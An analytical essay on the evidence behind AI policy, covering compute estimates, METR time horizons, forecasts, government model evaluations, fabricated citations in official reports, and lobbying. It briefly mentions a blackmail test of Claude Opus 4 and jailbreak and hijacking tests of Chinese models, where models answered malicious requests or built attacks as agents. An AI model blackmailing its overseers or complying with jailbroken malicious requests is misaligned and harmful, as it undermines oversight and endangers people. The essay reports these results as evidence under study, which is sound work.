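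Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts toward the total. If this model used 40 billion parameters per token, the total would be 3.6 × 10^24, below both thresholds.

When a developer keeps a model's size secret, Epoch can estimate the training compute from the hardware instead. It multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they probably achieved, typically 30% to 50%. For OpenAI's ImageGPT, 2,500 chip-days at an assumed 30% came to 8.1 × 10^21 operations. If Epoch doesn't know the hardware either, it can infer the compute from the model's test scores. Using such an estimate is rather circular for a regulator, because a compute threshold is supposed to be a proxy for ability. Epoch recommends leaving these estimates out of studies of how compute and ability are related.

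Epoch grades its estimates by how far off they might be. It is 90% confident that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate for the best grade, 10 for the middle one and about 31 for the worst. Its figure for GPT-4 has the worst grade because it relies on secondhand reports about the training. If the example above had the middle grade, the plausible range would run from 3.6 × 10^24 to 3.6 × 10^26, and a regulator couldn't tell whether either law applied.

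Regulators usually don't need an outside estimate of a model's training compute, because the developer has its own records and the law makes the developer responsible for the calculation. An outside estimate is more useful for identifying a company that should have come forward and hasn't. Even then, Epoch's figure may differ from the legal one, because SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and Epoch records it separately.

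Epoch AI's data probably matter more when lawmakers decide where to set a compute threshold. Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were trained with at least 10^25 operations. It projected that the number above 10^26 would grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030, and warned that this could make the threshold hard to operate. A rule meant for a few giant companies could then cover dozens of ordinary ones, unless it also has a revenue test, as parts of SB 53 do. California's technology department must review the law's definitions every year from 2027, and it will need projections like these to do so.

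### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures what a model can do in terms of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks. Sixty-six were small pieces of programming work that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 took between a minute and about 30 hours and covered software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The remaining seven were machine learning research problems of eight hours each.

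METR had skilled people attempt the tasks, and collected more than 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours. It averaged the times of those who succeeded, and used an estimate where it had no reliable measurement. Then it ran 13 models from 2019 to 2025 on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's results. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, h was about 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues also calculated horizons at 80% success and found them about five times shorter, so roughly ten minutes for this model. That implies a b of about 0.86, which would give the model a 12% chance on a task ten times longer than its horizon. The curve is quite gentle, and a "50-minute" model will fail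 some five-minute tasks and complete some that take a day.

The term "time horizon" misleads people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From seven months to four

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks and compared the old and new results (METR 2026). The long-run doubling time barely changed, from 196 days (range 162 to 223) to 197. For models released since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131, just inside the old estimate's range of 129 to 211.

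The choice of starting year greatly changes the forecast made by extending the line. Over two years, the horizon grows by a factor of 13 if it doubles every 197 days and by a factor of 48 if it doubles every 131 days.

METR was also running out of hard tasks. In a February progress report, METR (2026) called the new set "nearly saturated", and it had measured human times for only 5 of the set's 31 long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66, but didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. The newsletter Understanding AI quoted a colleague, David Rein, as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

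In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A referee of the 2025 paper could have checked the method but not the 2026 numbers, which METR posts on a web page as it produces them.

In July, the Federal Reserve's *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026) used METR's series for its first chart and Epoch's data on chip costs for its second. The accompanying table gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 11.98 hours, with a note that the 95% confidence intervals "are not shown". The note discloses the omission, but a reader who sees two decimal places won't guess that the true value could plausibly be less than half that or five times as much. Leaving out the intervals does little harm in a general report about the economy, but it would do much more in a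 law that imposed duties on any model with a horizon above ten hours.

METR replaced the saturated test in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also states in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. They did rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

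The same summary gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months, but the original figure was seven. Four months is roughly the doubling time since 2023 in the January revision. An aide who took the number from the news story would be citing a real METR estimate but attributing it to the wrong date and data.

### How well the time horizon holds up

Some criticisms concern the human times. METR averaged only the successful attempts, although just 286 of the 558 attempts on the longer tasks succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger's reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that including the failures would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10%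 in every version of the reanalysis. The blogger could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would affect the doubling time.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, asks whether equal steps in human time are equal steps in difficulty for a model. On 228 of METR's tasks, difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both tenfold increases as the same size.

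This could explain part of the apparent speed-up after 2023. In the Federal Reserve's table, the horizon rises through this easy stretch of the scale, from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 39 minutes for o1 in December 2024. But it can't explain the growth from o1 to GPT-5.2 a year later, when the horizon went from 39 minutes to almost six hours, doubling about every four months on the harder part of the scale.

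The most serious doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work. They are self-contained, and a computer can score them. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, and that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. METR replies that people should read a two-hour horizon as two hours of work for a new hire who doesn't know the project, and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs. It also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though they started from different levels. Some critics think 50% success is too low a threshold. METR answers that the trend at 80% is very similar, and that measuring 99% would take many more tasks.

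*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's series with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal one and 41 times longer than Google's. The gap between contractors and maintainers could explain a good part of this, but not Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. This finding rests on a few months of data from one company, and the extrapolations use scores on Epoch's index in place of new METR measurements. But if the slower growth continues, METR's defence that levels differ while trends agree will be hard to sustain.

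An official can therefore rely on the series as evidence that AI's ability to do well-defined software work has grown very quickly for years, but it is a poor source for estimating how many hours of an employee's work a particular model can replace.

### Forecasts

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far exceeds human ability. Its forecast of when AI would take over the research drew partly on METR's time horizon. Vice President JD Vance told *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May that he had read it, though he doubted that the United States could safely pause if China did not. In September, California committee staff cited the scenario in their analysis of SB 53.

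Other officials mention forecasts without saying who made them. On 3 February 2026, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Lord Leong answered for the government on when superintelligence would arrive, telling the Lords that "some experts" believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Peers could not check the forecasters' past accuracy without first finding out who they were.

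The AI Futures Project has moved its own forecasts to earlier dates. Before its November 2026 update, the earliest forecast from any contributor was even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. In the update, every contributor expected it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal. They put the chance that AI would outperform top experts at nearly everything before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

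The main new evidence was METR's estimate, published days earlier, that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR as estimating that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably caused most of the increase. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz places this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

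In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative, which suggests that cautious forecasts can be wrong too. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but an official who cites a forecast needs to give its date, as with a system card, because the same group may hold a quite different view a few months later.

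### Indexes

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many measurements into a single score, which can hide differences between models. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software benchmarks alone, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167 to GPT-6 Astra's 164. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would presumably care more about the software scores.

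A high score also does not guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch deserves credit for publishing this about its own measure.

Stanford's AI Index is a long annual report from which officials can take figures on investment, research and benchmark results. In January 2026, the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* compared private AI investment between 2013 and 2024 in the United States, at more than $470 billion, with that in the EU, at roughly $50 billion. The American total appears to come from the 2025 edition of the Index.

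The council, which advises President Trump, wrote that many measures of AI investment, performance and adoption were "doubling every few months". It presented this growth alongside the administration's plans to speed up AI development and deregulate. Supporters of frontier AI bills cite similar growth to argue for new rules. The data can't settle that disagreement, which is largely about what to do when a technology changes quickly.

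The council also treated AI that could do everything people can as generally outside the scope of its analysis. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter in the President's economic report that April, repeated much of the same explanation of "specialized" and "general" intelligence. So the government's economists used evidence of fast progress without accepting the forecasts that others base on it.

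### Why a single number appeals, and who stands behind it

These series are convenient for officials, even when the sample is small or the method is weak. A minister can fit "doubling every seven months" into a short answer, and staff can update a chart when the next figure comes out. Citing METR or Stanford also sounds more credible than citing a company with a product to sell.

The producers have ties to the companies. Epoch built FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, with money from OpenAI, and disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the test. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch later said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, and admitted that Epoch should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. An official citing Epoch on OpenAI's models should know about this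 episode, though it isn't evidence that Epoch's compute estimates are wrong.

With METR, the problem is readers' access to the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they can't check whether METR interpreted it correctly. METR wrote that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations.

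The series also depend on one another. *AI 2027* used METR's time horizon. According to Mowshowitz, METR's assessment of Anthropic used progress on Epoch's index. The November forecasts relied mainly on an estimate of the same kind. A legislator who hears the same message from METR, Epoch and the AI Futures Project may think three groups reached it independently, when they share much of the evidence. An error in the first measurement could affect all of them.

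METR's results can be partly checked against those of AISI, which is part of the British government. Baroness Lloyd told the Lords on 26 January 2026 that AISI had reported a sharp rise in AI capabilities over 18 months (Hansard, 2026). AISI runs its own tests of how long a cybersecurity task models can complete. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for task length fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. The tests cover only cybersecurity, so they can't confirm METR's exact figures, but they make it unlikely that the rapid growth is an accident of METR's tasks.

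## What do agency guidance and codes of practice cite?

The sources behind official guidance are easier to check than those behind a minister's answer in Parliament, because guidance often includes a list of references. In July 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI (AI 600-1). It describes twelve kinds of risk, from help with chemical and biological weapons to harmful bias, and suggests what organisations can do about each. About a third of its references link to arXiv.

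### The references in NIST's generative AI guide

The guide lists 104 sources. The table counts each source once, by the outlet NIST named or linked to. Papers that NIST linked on arXiv but also credited to a journal or conference share a separate row.

| What NIST cited | Entries | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv paper, no journal or conference named | 32 | 30.8% |
| arXiv link, with a journal or conference named | 3 | 2.9% |
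| Journal or conference article | 21 | 20.2% |
| Other research papers posted online, such as working papers | 5 | 4.8% |
| Government and intergovernmental documents | 17 | 16.3% |
| Think tanks, nonprofits, university centres and one blog | 10 | 9.6% |
| Companies and one trade group | 9 | 8.7% |
| News articles | 7 | 6.7% |
| Total | 104 | 100% |

The top row overstates how much of the research was unreviewed, because at least ten of the 32 papers had already appeared in a journal or at a peer-reviewed conference. Strubell's paper on the energy used to train language models appeared at a conference in 2019, five years before NIST cited the arXiv copy. *Nature* published a revised version of another paper, on what happens to models trained on other models' output, under a different title in the same week that the guide came out.

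If the other 22 papers and the five in the fourth row were all unreviewed, they would make up 44% of the 61 research papers, close to the 41.9% that Tran and colleagues found in public comments on federal AI proposals. This count covers only one document, though, and the journal row includes a few pieces, such as a commentary, that may not have been peer reviewed.

On biological weapons, the list includes the MIT class exercise, RAND's trial with teams of planners, a preprint on how language models differ from specialised biological design tools, and the journal comment on a drug-discovery system that proposed toxic chemicals. California's committee staff later used two of these four sources for SB 53. NIST had no peer-reviewed experiment on whether chatbots help people plan an attack, so excluding unreviewed work would have excluded the most direct evidence available.

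NIST relied less on developers' own documents. It listed OpenAI's GPT-4 system card and GPT-4 technical report separately, although the arXiv version of the report contains the card as an appendix. Ten of the 17 government documents it listed were NIST's own, mostly parts of its earlier framework for managing AI risk.

NIST's later guide to attacks on AI systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), cites many more works, over 340 in all. In a presentation about the guide, Vassilev measured the field's growth by counting arXiv papers and found more than 11,354 since 2021. No journal reviewed the guide, but it had other checks. Its authors included staff of the US and UK government institutes, a university researcher and two people from Cisco. The public commented on a draft, and the authors called the comments and suggested references "essential". NIST's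 Editorial Review Board then approved the guide on 20 March 2025. Federal information-quality rules may also bind NIST. Even so, the guide contained errors: NIST uploaded a corrected version within two weeks and posted a notice of another error in June.

### What the EU's Code asks developers to prove

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out what evidence developers should produce. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models that pose systemic risk under the Act.

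Signatories promise to evaluate these models with "high scientific and technical rigour", which the Code divides into three parts. Internal validity means that the test measures what the company says it measures and that no flaw in the set-up produced the result. External validity means that the result is evidence of how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means that someone who repeats the test with the same materials should get the same result. The evaluators must also try hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, so that a low score reflects the model rather than a lack of effort in testing.

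The blackmail test of Claude Opus 4 would score high on internal validity but low on external validity, because Anthropic controlled the scenario so closely.

The developer sends its results to the European Commission's AI Office in a model report, normally before it releases the model. The report must explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer initially decides whether either exception applies, so many models could go without outside testing unless the AI Office questions those decisions.

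None of these commitments requires review by a journal or conference. For information that doesn't come from testing the model, the Code suggests literature reviews alongside web searches, incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews. The Code's three parts of rigour are close to what a good referee would check, but here a regulator does the checking, and the public may see only a summary.

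### When the government runs the tests

Governments also produce their own evidence. In the United States, this is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 article by a former State Department official, counts five CAISI reports on Chinese models since January 2025.

NIST's September 2025 announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, summarises a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered such evaluations. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed why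 "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI called the results of its DeepSeek evaluation preliminary and said that its measures "are known to have methodological limitations", according to MeriTalk. It tested models from only one foreign company, so the report could hardly support a conclusion about foreign AI in general. But Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a reaction that the evaluation "confirms what people have long warned", so at least some readers treated it as conclusive.

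In September 2025 CAISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. But seven months later, CAISI (2026) found that the new DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Publishing the later result counts in CAISI's favour, since it didn't fit the Secretary's message.

### How CAISI decided that DeepSeek was eight months behind

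CAISI's V4 evaluation also gave officials a convenient number, putting DeepSeek's model about eight months behind American models. DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models that were about two months old. Both could be reporting their scores honestly, because they used different tests.

CAISI combined its scores with a method from educational testing, in which the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the exam questions. It gives each model an ability, a, and each task a difficulty, d, and finds the values that best fit the results, using the formula

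chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

A model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converts ability into points, and each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task are roughly 13 times DeepSeek V4's.

Most of the gap came from a few benchmarks. V4 scored between 96% and 97% on three mathematics contests, within four points of GPT-5.5 on each. On PortBench, where models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. It also did much worse on one test of abstract reasoning and one of hacking. CAISI weighted five subjects equally, so the single abstract reasoning test could count for as much as the three mathematics contests together. Someone who cared mainly about mathematics would reasonably have chosen other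 weights and got a shorter lag.

CAISI mentions no outside review of the evaluation, but it took two precautions that a referee would have wanted. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science test, to check that a setup error wasn't making the model look weaker than it was.

PortBench is harder to assess from outside, because CAISI built it and keeps it private. This stops developers from training a model on the answers, deliberately or by accident, but it also means nobody outside can check whether the tasks are fair. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used the same test to dispute another Chinese developer's claims about its model. An outside expert could inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement, which would be a small extra step for a result that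 might justify restrictions.

### A government assessment in one week

CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release. Moonshot planned to open the model for public download by 27 July, and no government could recall copies once people had downloaded them.

Because it was produced quickly, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) bases the model's overall hacking score on one benchmark of 41 tasks, and warns that this makes the score less certain. In a second test, a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the assessment discloses that nobody was defending the network.

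It also gives an older model, GLM-5.2, a score of 24% on the main benchmark. CAISI had reported 21.4% for the same model six days earlier, with a standard error of only 0.9 points. The institutes don't explain the difference, which may come from a change in the set-up. The difference doesn't affect the ranking, but a peer reviewer would probably have asked about it.

The Just Security article argues for using evaluations like these to support restrictions on Chinese models, though it notes that such restrictions don't always need test results. The Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024 because Russian law could compel the company to help the country's intelligence services, and the ban didn't depend on how well the software worked. For AI models, the article argues that published tests would make restrictions more credible to allies and more likely to survive in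 court.

If so, officials should read the tests closely. The article describes the safeguards of Chinese models as "consistently weak". In its July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI described the results as mixed. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a jailbreak, but never refused to build working attacks when acting as an agent. The publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on it all failed. The article isn't wrong about the general pattern, but it doesn't mention that the most recent full report found an improvement.

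Government testers also have interests. CAISI's parent department decides when to release its results. According to a Just Security article, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the department for months. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes CAISI under its newer name, lists among its tasks testing American and foreign systems and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A body with both tasks may still test fairly, but its comparisons of American and Chinese models would carry more weight if a second institute put its name to them. AISI's part in the Kimi K3 assessment therefore adds some credibility, although the two institutes share some testing software and could share its errors.

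### References to papers that do not exist

All the documents so far cite real work. Between 2025 and 2026, several governments published documents that did not.

The clearest case comes from outside AI policy. In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) changed the rules for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy, and required every recipient to teach "body literacy". According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), the notices gave seven citations in support. A lawyer for plaintiffs challenging the rules checked all seven. Two were to articles that did not exist. Three more named real authors but the wrong journals, and those authors' similar articles did not support HHS's claims. One of those articles was about sexually transmitted infections in adults with several partners.

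In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", though he did not find that anyone had used AI. His *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) blocked part of the policy while the case continued. The missing studies, which HealthDay (2026) gave as the reason, were only part of it. Education Week (2026) reported the judge's broader objection that an agency can't impose conditions Congress did not intend. He also found several of the new criteria unexplained.

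The other cases follow a similar pattern:

- ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published two reports in late 2025 with fabricated sources. heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, citing *Der Spiegel*, puts the number of wrong footnotes in one of them at 26 out of 492. Researchers at a German university noticed when they clicked on the links.
- South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy after journalists found problems with at least six of its 67 academic citations. CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* describes this case and a White House health report from May 2025.
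- A Canadian province paid Deloitte for a report on its shortage of nurses and doctors. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, found that it attached real researchers' names to several fake studies.

Peer review addresses the problem with citing a preprint, but it doesn't stop officials from citing a paper nobody opened. When NIST cites the MIT exercise, readers can open it, notice that it had no comparison group and give it less weight, which they can't do with a paper that doesn't exist. A rule that officials may cite only journal articles wouldn't have stopped HHS, because its false references looked like journal articles. The rule might even have made them harder to catch, since many journals charge for access and arXiv is free.

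A wrong detail in a citation doesn't prove that the citation was fabricated. NIST's guide credits *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* to "Stanford, S.", but the link leads to the right paper. The first author is Shibani Santurkar, who was then at Stanford University, so somebody evidently confused the person with the institution.

Opening every source is tedious, but at ten minutes each, one person could check all 104 references in NIST's guide in a little over two working days. That would be enough to confirm that each source exists and roughly supports the claim it is cited for. One of the 104 is a preprint on how well language models cite medical references, so the US government had published guidance that cited research on this problem two years before HHS issued its notices.

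## Who carries unreviewed findings to legislators and their staff?

Legislative aides who cover AI often need someone to explain what a new preprint or system card means. That person may be a fellow paid by a nonprofit, a company's lobbyist or a campaigner. These aides usually cover several other subjects too, and few can spare two working days to check one document's references.

### Small offices and little technical advice

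Congressional committees have just over half as many staff as at their peak in the early 1990s, according to *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (Lenhart, 2026). Members' own offices are also short of specialists. *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* (Irwin, 2026) reported that apparently no House member directly employed anyone to work only on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, was about to hire the first such staffer. British parliamentarians often have just two to five staff for all their work, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez).

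Congress had its own technology advisers until 1995, when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Max Moran, 2026) argues for rebuilding the office. Two other agencies do part of its work. The Congressional Research Service writes reports, which its own specialists review before release, and answers members' questions in confidence. The Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes and assesses new technologies. It normally asks the agencies it audits to comment on a draft, and someone from outside the team checks the facts against the evidence. These checks are serious, but both agencies mostly work from evidence that other people produced, and an audit can take many months. An aide who needs to know by tomorrow whether a developer's new result is sound will probably ask someone else.

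Sarah West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, disputes the idea that AI is too hard for Congress. In the institute's *Congress is racing to regulate AI*, she calls it "a convenient narrative" that hands accountability to the companies. She is right about many questions. Deciding who should pay when an AI agent shuts down a hospital, for example, takes no knowledge of neural networks. But few offices have the expertise needed to judge whether a written test can rule out help with biological weapons.

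The table compares documented cases of outside advice.

| Channel | Who pays | What the office gets | Written source left behind | Someone to argue the other side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon fellow in a Senate office | Horizon, from charitable grants | Daily advice and help with drafting | Office papers, seldom public | Other staff in the office |
| Company meeting | The company | News of its models and its preferred rules | Sometimes, such as OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint | None reported |
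| RAND researcher's proposal, 2023 | RAND, whose AI work had charitable grants | A plan for licensing AI developers | Yes, but not a public one | None reported |
| ControlAI briefing in Britain | ControlAI's donors | A case for regulation and a request to sign a statement | The statement | None reported |
| House roundtable, April 2026 | Congress, as host | Discussion with executives, academics and business users | Press reports | Yes |

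### Fellows on outside salaries

A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of experts who work temporarily in Congress or federal agencies. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has long run such a programme, and scientific societies pay for many of its congressional fellows. A newer group, TechCongress, placed 15 technologists in House and Senate offices and committees in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*.

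Fellows can bring knowledge that an office would struggle to hire. *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2026) describes a career that included two decades at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, much of it on machine learning, before a year advising Senator Mark Kelly. Someone with that background can read the methods section of a system card and explain any flaws to a senator.

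The Horizon Institute for Public Service has drawn the most criticism, because of its funding. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for Horizon's first fellows. Open Philanthropy has long worried that advanced AI could threaten human survival. In October 2023, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Horizon fellows were working in the offices of several senators leading on AI. One fellow had come straight from OpenAI to work for Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers.

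In the article, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would distract Congress from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and didn't direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied any financial motive and said rules for frontier models would cost companies like OpenAI and Anthropic the most. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides.

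The charge that Horizon was serving the AI industry's interests looks weak, because the companies did not all want licensing. An Anthropic co-founder had publicly opposed it that June. Raji's complaint is harder to dismiss. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said the programme valued ideological diversity. A funder doesn't need to give fellows instructions if it helps to choose people who already share its concerns. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, asked for full disclosure of where fellows came from, which seems a sensible minimum whatever the funder's motives.

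Horizon's money is still hard to trace. Zwetsloot wouldn't tell Politico how much still came from Open Philanthropy. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists about $30 million in grants, including $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the couple's own foundation. Roughly $17.7 million of the total passed through donor-advised funds and similar charities, which don't have to name the original donors.

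The programme has grown a good deal since the controversy. According to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*, it has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and plans to place another 35 in 2026. By the time the Washington Examiner published *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, nine fellows had gone to Republican congressional offices and six to Democratic ones.

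That article also raised a possible link between a fellow and a bill. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office didn't answer when asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Horizon said host offices decide what fellows work on, and a person close to Horizon said some fellows were sceptical of export controls. The fellow's presence in the office therefore shows only an opportunity to influence the bill.

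### What companies tell lawmakers in private

After Sam Altman declined to testify at Senator Hawley's hearing in September 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties in both chambers. Those meetings produced no public transcript or sworn answers, and critics had no chance to hear the company's claims and reply.

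Altman visits Washington at least once a quarter, OpenAI staff said in Claims Journal's *OpenAI CEO to Share Oversight Ideas in Wake of Trump AI Order* (2026). In June he went from office to office promoting a written blueprint for federal oversight that included mandatory model review, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. Aides could show that document to someone who disagreed with it. That would have been harder with an April briefing in which OpenAI and Anthropic described their new hacking-capable models to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) notes that Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from public release, so few outside experts could have checked the description by using the model.

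That month, a House Oversight subcommittee tried a different format, bringing lawmakers together with executives, academics and business users, as described in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*. SecurityWeek quotes one of the academics, law professor Spencer Overton, telling members that voters expected them, "not companies", to provide protection. Members are unlikely to hear that in a meeting with only a company's staff.

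It is hard to establish whether companies' private meetings change policy. West thought senators were friendly to Altman at a 2023 hearing because of events like his private dinner with lawmakers. But Altman had also urged Congress to license companies like his, and that alone may have pleased them. Revolving Door Project, a group hostile to OpenAI, reports on its page *Sam Altman* that the company collaborated with the White House on President Trump's June 2026 executive order, which set up voluntary government testing of models before release. If this is right, OpenAI helped shape the terms of its own oversight, though through the White House rather than Congress.

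### Comparing the money

The Revolving Door Project puts OpenAI's federal lobbying spending at $1.02 million in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic spent more, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Much of Anthropic's lobbying concerned its dispute with the Pentagon, and OpenAI's filing listed copyright and cloud computing as well as cybersecurity, so only part of the spending went toward AI safety rules.

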